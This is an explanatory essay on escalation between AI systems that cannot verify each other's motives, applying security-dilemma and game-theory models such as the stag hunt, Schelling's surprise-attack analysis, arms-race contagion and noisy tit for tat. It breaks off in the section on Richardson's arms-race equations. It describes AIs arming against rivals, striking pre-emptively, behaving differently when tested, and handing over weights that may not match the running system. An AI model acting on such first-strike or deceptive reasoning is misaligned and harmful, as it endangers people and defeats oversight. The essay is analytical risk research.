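# Escalation between AI systems that cannot verify each other's motives

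## The claim and the ideas needed to judge it

Escalation between AI systems is a possible form of conflict in which two or more powerful AI agents respond to each other's attacks and precautions with increasingly harsh measures of their own. Some writers on AI expect it wherever the agents cannot verify what the others want. They take their reasoning from the study of war, where scholars have long debated how governments that would prefer peace end up fighting. These writers are describing systems more capable and more independent than today's, so their case rests on argument and on analogies with states and with weaker models.

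Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how this escalation could occur between humans and an AI. Humans could stop a dangerous AI only before it became superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any person. The AI could foresee the attempt, so each side might have reason to strike first, although both would prefer to cooperate. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* (2018), consider conflict between AIs. They argue that any AI whose aims span the whole planet would arm itself against real or possible rivals. This includes benevolent AIs, which would need planet-wide reach to protect people from other AIs. The rivals might also appear almost together. If a thousand teams each built such an AI at a random time within one year, the first two would appear about eight hours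 apart.

Put in order, the claim is a chain of five steps.

1. One AI does something that another can read as hostile. It may be an attack, or only a precaution, such as copying itself onto more machines.
2. The other AI raises its estimate that the first is hostile.
3. On the higher estimate, a harsher response looks necessary.
4. The first AI, which knows what it meant, sees a response out of all proportion and raises its own estimate in turn.
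5. Neither can establish the other's motives from its words, its conduct or its internal workings, so neither can find the mistake, and the next round starts from a worse opinion than the last.

This sequence can occur even if both AIs are friendly, in the sense that their aims include no harm to people or to each other. Political scientists call such a sequence a spiral.

Escalation is not guaranteed, however. An act should raise an AI's estimate that another system is hostile only if a hostile system would be more likely to do it than a friendly one. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 10% chance that its neighbour is hostile, and then sees the neighbour copy itself onto thousands of new machines. If a hostile system would do that 90% of the time and a friendly one 30% of the time, the estimate should rise to 25%. If friendly systems would do it just as often as hostile ones, the estimate should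 stay at 10%. Whether a 25% chance of hostility justifies an attack depends on what the AI stands to lose by waiting.

### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains why waiting is dangerous. In a security dilemma, the steps one party takes to protect itself make another less safe. Britain before the First World War needed a navy big enough to guard its shipping lanes, but a navy that size could also raid any coast and cut off any rival's colonies. The problem seldom arises in private life, where people can protect themselves without threatening others, for example by putting bars on their windows.

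Jervis works from Rousseau's stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag, the outcome each likes best. A hunter who leaves to chase a rabbit gets the rabbit, and those who stayed get nothing. Each hunter therefore ranks joint cooperation first, then defecting while the others cooperate, then everyone defecting, and cooperating alone last. If those outcomes have illustrative values of 4, 3, 2 and 1, cooperating is the better choice when the other side is more than 50% likely to cooperate. If only hostile systems defect, an AI that puts the chance of hostility at 25% should therefore cooperate. But if cooperating alone means something close to destruction, with a value of −3, the threshold rises to about 83%, and the same 25% suspicion makes attack the better choice.

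The arithmetic supports Jervis's view that the harm from being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor had shown itself. Austria had strong powers on every side and could not wait, so it claimed a right to intervene in its neighbours' affairs. An AI that could survive a surprise attack, perhaps by keeping copies in many places, could wait as Britain did, unless the copies themselves alarmed its rivals.

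*The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) identifies the two variables that Jervis said determine how severe the dilemma is: whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether an observer can tell offensive means from defensive ones. Software seems to do badly on the second, because a program that finds flaws in other programs is equally useful for fixing them and for breaking in.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) applies a game of this kind to humans and an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at most mental work. The humans either trust the AGI or try to shut it down, and the AGI either cooperates or fights. The game has two stable outcomes, mutual attack and mutual peace. Peace can hold when the AGI would lose by fighting, but that condition may no longer hold if the AGI expects an imminent human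 attack. The model assumes that each party knows the other's incentives. This assumption fails when motives are opaque, so peace is less secure than the model suggests.

### First strikes and arms races

A first strike is an attack by a party that has not yet been attacked. It is pre-emptive if it forestalls an attack that the striker thinks is imminent. During the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev assured Kennedy that the Soviet Union could not successfully attack the United States, so that Kennedy would see no reason to pre-empt. A preventive strike forestalls a future shift in power. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) gives the example of the German leaders of 1914, who believed that time was against them and that a quick victory would soon be out of reach.

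Proof that a rival does not plan to attack today removes the reason for a pre-emptive strike, but it does little to remove the reason for a preventive one, which is the fear that the rival will be far stronger next year. Rendall and colleagues see a danger of preventive war between states if one country's AIs begin to improve themselves at runaway speed, though they find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless activity. AIs that could each improve themselves would pose the same problem to one another.

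In an arms race, each side builds up because the other does, as Britain and Germany did with their fleets before 1914. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) cites one scholar's criterion for an arms race, which is military spending that grows by more than 10% a year, compared with a historical average of 4 to 5%. Fast growth alone does not show that a rival caused it, and the claim about AI systems requires both fast growth and a rival as its cause.

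### Threats, concessions and the motive nobody can see

In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis contrasted two accounts of how conflicts escalate. An MIT course handout, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (2017), summarizes them. In the spiral model, one government punishes another, believing this will improve its behaviour. The second government, angry or frightened, becomes more aggressive. The first concludes that it was too mild and punishes harder, until two sides with only minor differences are close to war. In the deterrence model, the original mistake is a concession. An aggressive government takes it for weakness, demands more, and dismisses the final warning.

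Conciliation is therefore the safer policy if the opponent is frightened, but the more dangerous one if the opponent is knowingly aggressive. The right choice depends on the opponent's motive, which is hidden. Jervis concluded that followers of the two models mostly disagreed about the intentions of particular states. The handout adds that some aggressors sincerely see themselves as the injured party, and that conciliation may be safer with them. It also notes that concessions are riskier when they make the recipient stronger, as giving computing power to an AI would.

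Leaders have misjudged other countries' motives in both directions. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because of what they believed about the origins of the First World War. In 1950, as American troops moved towards the Chinese border at the Yalu river, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene, because he thought the Chinese understood that the Americans were no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders attributed it to unremitting Chinese hostility. A year earlier, Acheson had told the Senate that any country which took the NATO treaty as a threat should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. On that reasoning, the other side's fear counts as evidence against it, which is the fourth step of the chain.

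Jervis thinks that governments overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, partly because they assume their own good intentions are obvious. AIs may not make this mistake. Rendall and colleagues accept that an AGI might be less prone to the emotions and mental shortcuts that distort human decisions, but they also warn that it can pick up human biases from training on human data.

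Better judgement would not end every spiral, because some involve no mistake. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals* (2018), attributes some spirals to a false belief that threats make others yield, and some to ignorance of what others care about, as at the Yalu in the Korean War. But he also describes a spiral in which a government knows that its defences threaten a neighbour, expects the neighbour to respond, and goes ahead because it has no other way to be safe.

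Hostility can also rise because two sides have conflicting aims. The United States and Japan traded threats and countermeasures through the 1930s until the attack on Pearl Harbor. Jervis holds that this exchange, though it resembles a spiral, largely revealed an existing conflict of aims. In his account, Japan preferred risking defeat to giving up its dominance of China. The AIs that Turchin and Denkenberger describe may be closer to this case than to the chain of misreadings. If each needs control of the whole planet to do its work, each has good reason to fear the other, and understanding the other's motives accurately would not reassure either of them.

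### Why an AI's motives may be opaque

A motive is what a system is trying to bring about. A rival will often have better evidence of the system's capabilities and statements than of its motive. Capabilities can alarm a rival whatever the motive behind them. For example, Sir Edward Grey, the British Foreign Secretary, told Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no naval victory could bring the British any nearer to Berlin.

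An AI's statements about its motives are weak evidence, because a hostile AI can announce peaceful aims as easily as a friendly one. Game theorists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender loses nothing by sending it and nobody is bound by it. But cheap talk can sometimes be informative. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) modelled crises in which a threatened state has options besides backing down or standing firm, and found that an adversary's cheap talk can change what others believe about its intentions. The result is about states, whose rivals can respond to what they hear, and it doesn't rule out lying.

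Conduct is better evidence, but too many different motives could explain it. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI, developers reward a system for what it does. Rendall and colleagues point out that the system's reasons stay largely unknown, because a wide variety of goals can produce the same behaviour. The most advanced models can also frequently tell when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour in response. One would expect a spotless record from both a friendly system and a patient hostile one, and evidence that both would produce equally often should not change an estimate of which kind a system is.

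The remaining option is to inspect the AI system itself. A present-day language model consists largely of weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs score well. Nobody writes goals into the weights, and no single weight can be read as a goal the way a line of an ordinary program can be read as an instruction. Evaluators have partial methods for checking real models, but a rival AI might see only what the other side chose to show. Jervis cites a historian's remark that even the most suspicious member of Disraeli's cabinet would have calmed down on reading the czar's telegrams to his ambassador in London. But if the czar had known that the British were reading them, he could have written them to deceive. If an AI hands over a copy of its weights, its rival has a similar reason for doubt, because the copy may not be the system that is running.

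### Being friendly and being able to show it

An AI can therefore be friendly without being able to prove it. Proof requires verification, a check by another party whose result a hostile system could not easily fake. Without such a check, a friendly AI gives its rival the same evidence as a well-behaved hostile one and can expect the same treatment. Making every AI friendly would keep initial suspicion low if everybody knew that builders nearly always succeeded, but it would not give any particular AI a way to clear itself once suspicion had risen.

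An AI would also have to prove the right thing about its motives. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns that aligning each AI with the people it serves cannot prevent conflict if those people's interests diverge. If an AI proved conclusively that it was loyal to its owner, a rival would learn only that the AI was loyal to the rival's enemy.

Even proof that an AI is friendly towards everyone could go out of date. Jervis observed that governments cannot bind their successors, and that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that the other side will not become aggressive later. He still thought inspection worth having, because it relieves immediate worries and gives warning. An AI that retraining might alter faces a commitment problem, meaning that it cannot bind itself to keep an agreement that it may later gain by breaking. Hammond and colleagues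 count commitment problems and uncertainty about what others will do among the major causes of costly conflict. They suggest that mutual transparency and credible commitments may offer advanced AIs new remedies, though many of the existing results are theoretical.

Several of the cases below test whether suspicion leads to attack or build-up without any hostile aim: Schelling's householder and burglar, the models of retaliation and arsenals, and the dispute over two well-meaning AIs. The experiments with language models test for arms races, first strikes and misread intent in simulated conflicts. The theory of programs that read each other's code and the attempts to check present-day models bear on the fifth step, whether either side could discover its mistake in time.

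## Schelling's householder and burglar: attack out of fear of attack

A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. The burglar would prefer to leave quietly, and the householder would prefer to let him, but either may shoot for fear that the other is about to. Thomas Schelling, an economist who became one of the leading nuclear strategists of the Cold War, used this scene in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) to ask whether two sides that both want peace could reason their way into a fight. He wrote the analysis in 1958 for RAND, a defence think tank, as *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, and reprinted it in the book, which first appeared in 1960.

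Each side's fear justifies the other's. If the burglar expects a shot, he has a motive to fire first, so the householder is right to expect a shot from him. This process can start before either man has done anything that the other could misread. Schelling had the United States and the Soviet Union in mind, but he saw the same problem between business partners who could each run off with the joint assets.

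### When attacking pays

The table gives illustrative values for each outcome, the householder's before the burglar's.

| | Burglar waits | Burglar attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Householder waits** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Householder attacks** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

As in the stag hunt, both do best if both wait. Let *p* be the chance that the burglar attacks. If the householder waits, he gets 4 when the burglar waits and nothing when the burglar attacks, so he can expect 4(1 − *p*). If he attacks, he gets 3 when the burglar waits and 1 when the burglar attacks, so he can expect 3(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 3 − 2*p*. Attacking is therefore better when *p* is greater than one half.

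Schelling derived the threshold by comparing two mistakes. The householder's payoff falls from 4 to 3 if he attacks a burglar who would have waited, and from 1 to 0 if he waits and the burglar attacks. Because he loses the same amount either way, he should attack only when an attack on him is more likely than not.

A friendly AI would hate to harm a peaceful neighbour, so it might value that outcome at 1 instead of 3. It would then lose 3 by attacking one by mistake, and its threshold for attacking would rise to 75%. But a friendly AI may also have more to lose by waiting. If people depended on it for protection, it might lose 9 by being caught unprepared, and the threshold would fall to 25%.

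### Fear does not always feed on itself

Suspicion does not have to grow, even when the householder fears the burglar and the burglar fears the householder's fear. Schelling first tried to write this situation down as an endless series of probabilities: that the other side really wants to attack, that it thinks I want to, that it thinks I think it wants to, and so on. He gave up on the series because he had no rule for deriving the terms and had to guess each one separately.

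He then gave each player a fixed chance of attacking irrationally or by accident, and let both players know both chances. He set the value of peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, a simultaneous attack at 0 and being surprised at −0.5. These values also put the threshold at one half. When each player's chance was 20%, a policy of waiting was worth 0.64 to each and attacking 0.4, so both chose to wait. When one player's chance rose to 80%, the other attacked in self-defence, and the unreliable player, foreseeing this, attacked as well.

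The chance of attack either stayed where it started or jumped to certainty, so the fear did not multiply in either case. If both players can see that the basic risk is too small to justify shooting, they can also see that neither has reason to shoot out of fear, and further layers of suspicion add no risk. This is a serious difficulty for the claim that AIs must escalate whenever they have some doubt about each other, because two calculating systems that knew the risk was this small would not attack out of fear.

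The danger can still grow over time. In another version of Schelling's model, the players take turns, and each move brings a new chance of an irrational attack. A 5% chance per move becomes about 40% over ten moves and 64% over twenty. If the total is high enough, whoever moves first attacks at once. AIs that made thousands of decisions a day would need a far lower chance of error per decision than governments do to keep the total risk as low.

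Schelling did find that fear multiplies when he dropped the assumption that both men calculate coolly. If fright makes the householder more likely to shoot by mistake, a burglar who sees his hand shake becomes more frightened, which frightens the householder further. Imperfect warning systems have the same effect even when nobody is nervous. A radar operator can mistake a seagull for a bomber or a bomber for a seagull, and for a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. A government that fears attack will accept weaker evidence of one, so it will have more false alarms and become more dangerous to its rival, which then has reason to lower its own standard of evidence. This process may level off or keep escalating, depending on how fast false alarms increase.

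An AI that watched its networks for intruders would face the same choice. If it treated every probe as the start of an attack, it would seldom be surprised, but it would often retaliate when no one was attacking.

### When players differ and nobody knows how much

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) drops Schelling's assumption that calculating players know each other's odds. In its model, two governments decide at the same moment whether to buy new weapons. Each government's type is its cost of arming, which only it knows. Nearly all types would prefer that neither side armed, but a few would arm whatever the other did.

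The same reasoning applies in the dark house. Suppose that 10% of the people who might be standing there would attack regardless. Each of the other 90% would attack only if the chance of being attacked exceeded some threshold. These thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and nobody knows anyone else's. Everyone can expect at least a 10% chance of attack, so the tenth of the 90% with thresholds below 10% should attack too. That raises the expected share of attackers to 19%. Now everyone with a threshold below 19% should attack, and the share becomes 27.1%, then 34.4%. It passes half at the seventh step and keeps rising towards 100%. Each person can work through these steps before anyone has fired.

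Even if only 1% would attack regardless and the other thresholds remained spread evenly, the share that attacks would still approach 100%, only more slowly.

A gap in the thresholds can keep attacks from spreading. If 10% of people attack regardless and everyone else attacks only when the risk of being attacked is at least 20%, the 10% risk prompts no one else to attack, and the share stays at 10%. Everyone might still attack if they were certain that everyone else would, but a few hostile people are no longer enough to cause this. The outcome depends less on the hostile minority than on the people who are almost as ready to attack.

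Baliga and Sjöström formalize this argument. Let *F*(*c*) be the share of types whose cost of arming is *c* or less, and let *d* be the loss from being unarmed when the other side arms. If *F*(*c*) × *d* is at least as large as *c* at every possible cost, all types arm, no matter how few would have armed anyway. An even spread of costs meets this condition. The condition fails if low-cost types are scarce enough, or if each side is nearly certain of the other's cost. In this model, perfectly rational governments arm even when they understand the spiral, whereas Jervis had thought that actors who understood it could avoid it.

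How far this applies to AIs depends on how varied they are. Many developers using different methods might produce something like the even spread of thresholds. A few systems trained in similar ways might all have high thresholds, or all have low ones.

### What a reliable check would change

When both sides already know the odds, as in Schelling's first model, verifying motives helps only if the danger comes from hidden hostility. Proof of peaceful motives would then bring the risk below the threshold. If the danger comes from accidents, the remedy is better engineering. If warning systems are imperfect, verification helps somewhat, because a less frightened side can demand stronger evidence before it retaliates, but some false alarms will remain.

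Preventing an attack is harder with the even spread of thresholds. Suppose a public check proves that the burglar is not hostile but does not reveal his threshold. The householder may still be one of the 10% who attack regardless, so a jumpy burglar has reason to shoot. An ordinary householder then has reason to fear a jumpy burglar, and the share of attackers climbs to 100% as before. A friendly AI would be in the same position if it proved its friendliness but not its threshold.

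Now suppose the check reveals that the burglar's threshold is 60%. He will not attack over a 10% risk, and the householder knows this, so the reasoning stops there. Baliga and Sjöström similarly found that contagion cannot take hold if one side's preferences are common knowledge, meaning that both sides know them, both know that the other knows, and so on. A secret inspection would not be enough, because a burglar who did not know that the householder had learned his threshold would still expect to be shot at and would still shoot.

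Checking both sides for hostility would remove the original 10%, but if thresholds are evenly spread, the check would have to be nearly perfect. If it missed one hostile person in ten, about 1% of those it cleared would be hostile, and even 1% is enough to start the escalation. If no thresholds were below 20%, the same check would leave only a 1% risk. How accurate a check AIs would need therefore depends on how much suspicion the friendly ones can tolerate.

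Talk might partly substitute for verification. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, governments can engage in cheap talk by sending a dovish or a hawkish message before they decide whether to arm. Governments that are fairly ready to arm, but not determined to, care most about matching what the other side does, and they do better by admitting they are hawks. The peaceful and the truly aggressive both say "dove". The contagion stops because the fairly tough governments are no longer among those claiming to be doves. If the aggressive types are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero.

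The drawback is that the peaceful majority sometimes trust a government they should not. In 1935, for example, Britain signed a naval agreement that limited the German fleet to 35% of the size of the British fleet, but Hitler did not intend to keep it. The result also does not apply to war if striking first gives a large advantage, because a side that would gain by attacking even a peaceful opponent is not acting out of fear.

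A message is harder to fake if sending it requires a sacrifice. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) models two groups that meet repeatedly and have poor memories of their last encounter. In the model, private reassurances that require a sacrifice make conflicts less likely to start. If the sacrifice is too small, hostile groups copy the message, and if it is too large, nobody sends it. The reassurances do not shorten conflicts that have already begun.

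### How often states have struck first out of fear

Pre-emptive wars have been rare, which suggests that reciprocal fear is not a common cause of war. According to Betts's *Striking First* (2003), the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three in a 1995 article subtitled "Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen". They were the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967. That is about 4% of the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997 that Lindley analysed in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (2006).

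Betts thinks pre-emption is rare because governments can seldom tell whether an opponent is preparing to attack or only taking precautions. In his account, leaders who are unsure of an opponent's motives hesitate, because the losses from starting a war are certain and the enemy's attack is not. This is almost the reverse of the claim about AIs. In the terms of the table, uncertainty has usually left governments below their thresholds.

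The three exceptions were not equally well founded. Betts believes American forces would almost certainly not have attacked China after reaching the Yalu. In 1914 the great powers relied on rapid mobilization and offensive plans, so once one began to mobilize, the others felt they had to follow. Betts approves only of Israel's attack in 1967, when Egypt had closed the Strait of Tiran and Israel could not keep its reservists away from their jobs for long without risking economic collapse.

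Lindley's own count is very different, with 29% of the 79 wars classed as pre-emptive or preventive, or 19 to 33% depending on the coding rules. But he counted wars that a state content with the existing order started against one that wanted to change it, and his data do not show how imminent the threat was. His figure is therefore compatible with Reiter's if most of these wars were preventive. Betts also thinks preventive wars are common, at least judging by the reasons attackers give. On the International Security Podcast (2025), Barry Posen interprets Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a preventive war. Fear of a rival's future strength may also be a greater danger between AIs than fear of an imminent attack.

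Counting pre-emptive wars may also understate how much fear contributes to war. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a teaching page, explains that purely pre-emptive wars are rare because the advantage of striking first seldom exceeds the total losses from a war. A smaller advantage still narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept, so it can help cause wars that no one would classify as pre-emptive.

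Reiter's count is good evidence that states do not easily attack out of fear of being attacked. It is weaker evidence about AIs, because they might not share states' reasons for waiting.

### Brakes that AIs might lack or keep

A surprise attack may fail, which is one reason to wait. With peace worth 1 and a successful surprise attack worth 0.5, a player should attack when the risk of being attacked exceeds 50%. If only half of surprise attacks succeed, the threshold rises to 75%. Schelling concluded that a country can make itself safer by visibly limiting its own ability to surprise its enemy, or even by paying to improve the enemy's warning system. He compared this to two distrustful partners who each put a padlock on their shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

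The same logic can favour larger arsenals. Deterrence depends on how many missiles would survive to retaliate. Suppose each attacking missile destroys one enemy missile 80% of the time, and a country needs ten survivors to deter an attack. If both sides have 100 missiles, about 20 survive a first strike. If both agree to keep only 20, about 4 survive, so the agreement makes a first strike more attractive. Schelling warned that thinking about surprise attack could reverse the usual case for disarmament in this way.

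Keeping copies in many places might help an AI survive a first strike. But a stored copy cannot retaliate until it has a computer to run on, and the largest models need specialized chips in data centres that are hard to hide. Identical copies also share the same flaws, so one successful intrusion might disable them all. Deterrence would therefore depend on whether AIs could protect running systems as well as stored copies.

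Armies take days or weeks to assemble, usually in view of other countries, and this has given governments time to reconsider. An attack through computer networks could take effect in seconds, after months of preparation that the target never noticed, leaving little time to check whether an alarm was false. But slow mobilization also contributed to the danger in 1914 and 1967, because a country that fell behind could not catch up and a country that had mobilized could not stay ready for long. Software could stay on alert for years at little cost, and an AI that never had to stand down would not need to attack for fear of losing its readiness.

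Governments also answer to voters and allies. The United States did not use its early monopoly on nuclear weapons to attack the Soviet Union, and *Historical Trends on Preemption* says the most important reason was probably a strong moral aversion to starting wars. A friendly AI might share that aversion, but it could not count on the same from a rival whose motives it could not verify. Two AIs that depended on people for electricity, chips and repairs would have another reason for restraint, because those people might shut down whichever one attacked first. This restraint would weaken as the AIs learned to do without human help.

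## Retaliation after a misread act, and the growth of arsenals

Schelling's householder and burglar meet once and have seconds to decide. Two AIs working on the same networks might deal with each other thousands of times, and each could base its next move on the other's last one. A peaceful AI would have many chances to show restraint, but a single misunderstanding could affect every later exchange.

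### One mistake, endless retaliation

The usual model of repeated dealings is the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Unlike in the stag hunt, defecting earns a player more points in any single round whatever the other player does, so players cooperate only for the sake of later rounds.

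Tit for tat is the best-known rule for this game. A player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The rule did very well in computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, but it performs poorly when players make mistakes. In the table, A and B both follow tit for tat, and in round 2 B mistakes A's cooperation for a defection.

| Round | A's move | B's move | Payoffs (A, B) |
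|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | cooperates (B sees a defection) | cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |
| 6 | defects | cooperates | 5, 0 |

B defects in round 3 to punish a defection that never happened. A punishes B for that in round 4, B punishes A in round 5, and so on forever, although neither makes another mistake. Each now averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

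Only another mistake can break the pattern, and it may make things worse. Suppose B has just defected while A cooperated. If A mistakes the defection for cooperation, both return to cooperating in the next round. If B instead mistakes A's cooperation for a defection, both defect until someone errs again. In a long game, both players cooperate in a quarter of the rounds, both defect in another quarter, and they take turns defecting in the remaining half. Their average payoff per round is (3 + 1 + 5 + 0) / 4, or 2.25. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that they would do equally well by choosing their moves at random.

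Making mistakes rarer does not raise this long-run average unless it eliminates them altogether. Rarer mistakes delay the first feud but also prolong it, because the players need another mistake to end it. If each move goes wrong with probability *e*, ending the feud takes on the order of 1/*e* rounds, according to *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016).

This feud is simpler than the spiral in the claim about AIs. No retaliation is harsher than the one before, and the players form no opinion of each other's motives. The hostility comes entirely from the rule they follow. People seem vulnerable to the same problem. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* that unintended errors made people less cooperative when their partner played strict tit for tat.

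### How much to forgive

A player can end the feud by cooperating after a defection instead of retaliating. Suppose A and B each cooperate one time in three after the other defects. A misread move then leads to two retaliations on average, and the chance of ten or more is below 2%. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, each player's long-run average payoff is about 2.97 per round, compared with 2.25 under strict tit for tat.

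Forgiving more often would end feuds sooner, but it would also reward cheating. A player who defects once against a forgiving opponent and then goes back to cooperating scores 5 instead of 3 for the defection, a gain of 2. If the opponent retaliates two times in three, and each retaliation lowers the cheat's score by 3, the expected loss is also 2. Cheating therefore yields no average gain when the opponent forgives a third of defections, and yields a gain when the opponent forgives more.

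The economist Per Molander derived the general limit in 1985. Let *T* be the payoff for defecting alone, *R* for joint cooperation, *P* for joint defection and *S* for cooperating alone. The highest safe rate of forgiveness is the smaller of 1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*) and (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*). With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, these are one third and one half, so the limit is one third. At a rate of one half, a player who always defected against the forgiving player would earn as much as one who always cooperated.

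Forgiving at even the safe rate lowers a player's score against an enemy that always defects. A player who forgives a third of the enemy's attacks averages 0.67 points a round instead of 1, while the enemy averages 2.33 instead of 1. This loss is tolerable if each attack does limited damage and the game continues, but an AI that a single successful attack could disable might have no later rounds to recover in.

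Pavlov is another rule that can restore cooperation. A player using it cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects if they did not. After B's misreading, both would defect once and then return to cooperation. But against a player who always defects, a Pavlov player cooperates every other round and loses out each time. Tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, beat ordinary tit for tat in a tournament that altered 10% of all moves at random, where tit for tat came sixth of 21.

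Another remedy is contrition, in which a player who has defected by accident accepts the punishment and does not hit back. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* found that generosity worked very well against players who had not adapted to errors, while contrition restored cooperation even faster among players who had. However, contrition requires a player to know that it made a mistake. In the table, A has done nothing wrong and B does not know that it misread A, so neither has any reason to be contrite.

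None of this helps if mistakes are very common. When half of all moves go wrong, the other side's last move reveals nothing about what it intended, and the best response is always to defect.

### When fighting stops being evidence

*Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) models two groups that, unlike players who copy each other, consider why the other side is fighting. Each group is either normal, meaning it prefers peace if it expects peace in return, or hostile, meaning it always fights. The groups take turns to act, and a different member acts each time, knowing only how the other group's last act looked. A peaceful act sometimes looks hostile, but a hostile one never looks peaceful.

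Suppose each group starts with a 10% suspicion that the other is hostile, and 5% of peaceful acts look hostile. If the first group's first act looks hostile, the second group's suspicion should rise to 69%. If normal groups act peacefully only when their suspicion is below 30%, the second group responds with a hostile act. The next member of the first group sees that act without knowing what provoked it, and fights in turn.

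The fighting itself gradually loses its value as evidence. Once it has started, a normal group fights just as a hostile one does, so the latest attack reveals only that fighting started at some point. Meanwhile, the number of occasions on which a misreading could have started it keeps growing. Let *μ* be the initial suspicion, *π* the chance that a peaceful act looks hostile and *t* the number of such occasions. Someone who sees a hostile act should then put the chance that the other group is hostile at

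*μ* / (*μ* + (1 − *μ*)(1 − (1 − *π*)^*t*)).

In the example this falls from 69% after one occasion to 44% after three and just under 30% after six. At that point a normal group tries a peaceful act even though it has just seen a hostile one. If the other group is also normal and reads the act correctly, peace returns until the next misreading. If the other group is hostile, the attempt fails, and the normal group tries again six turns later.

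Making misreadings rarer would reduce fighting only slightly. If only 1% of peaceful acts looked hostile, fights would start less often, but each hostile-looking act would be stronger evidence of hostility, and a group would wait 30 turns before it tried peace. Two normal groups would still be fighting about 14% of the time, compared with 16% when the error rate was 5%. Acemoglu and Wolitzky proved that the share of time spent fighting does not approach zero as misreadings become rare, unless the initial suspicion shrinks too. With an initial suspicion of 1% and an error rate of 5%, the first hostile-looking act would raise a group's estimate that the other is hostile to only 17%, and no fight would follow. Widespread and well-known success in building friendly AIs could therefore prevent some feuds by lowering initial suspicion.

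The cycle also depends on poor memory. If a group learned that the fighting began when the other side misread one of the group's peaceful acts, it would know that the other side had only been responding, and would stop. Remembering only a fixed number of recent acts is not enough, because the fighting may have begun earlier. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that even people with access to history books disagree about who started a conflict. They contrast their result with a 2013 model by Rohner, Thoenig and Zilibotti in which information accumulates and the groups end up in permanent war or permanent peace.

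Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought repeated civil wars from the 1850s. After the Liberal leader Jorge Eliécer Gaitán was murdered in 1948, Conservatives took the rioting in Bogotá for a Liberal move against them, and a new civil war followed. Some of the most hard-line leaders initiated the power-sharing agreement that ended it in 1957. The case fits the cycle, but it does not show that the two parties made peace because they could no longer learn anything about each other's motives from the fighting.

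### Paying to reassure a rival

Gyarmathy and Lukyanov extended this model by letting one side give something up to send a reassuring message. Normal groups do this only after an encounter that alarmed them, and mistrust limits how much they will give up. A sender that sees a 40% chance that the other side is hostile will give up at most 60% of the value of a peaceful encounter. Messages that require no sacrifice have no effect in this model, because hostile senders also want the other side to lower its guard.

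Members of their groups remember one earlier encounter, perhaps wrongly, and cannot work out how long the fighting has lasted, so they do not reason their way out of a fight as Acemoglu and Wolitzky's groups do. The fight ends only when someone mistakes an attack for a peaceful act, so private reassurance cannot shorten it. If such mistakes happen 5% of the time, a fight lasts 20 encounters on average, and at 1% it lasts 100.

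If there is any chance that reassurances will leak, the model has two stable outcomes under a wide range of conditions. In one, the first leaked success convinces everyone that peace will hold, and it does. In the other, a leaked failure convinces everyone that reassurance is worthless, and normal groups fight forever. The model does not determine which outcome occurs, because that depends on how everyone expects everyone else to react. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov therefore prefer private channels unless the public is likely to respond well to a single success. AIs that kept permanent, widely available logs of their dealings would give up that privacy.

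### When arsenals grow without limit

Groups in these models either fight or keep the peace. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, wanted to describe how much two rivals would arm. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets out his equations:

*dx/dt* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

*dy/dt* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the two sides' arms, and *dx/dt* is the rate at which the first side's arms increase. *k* measures how strongly that side reacts to its rival's arms, and *a* measures how strongly the burden of its own arms holds it back. The term *g*, which Richardson called the grievance, covers every reason to arm that does not depend on the rival's arsenal. The second equation has the same form, with *l*, *b* and *h* in place of *k*, *a* and *g*.

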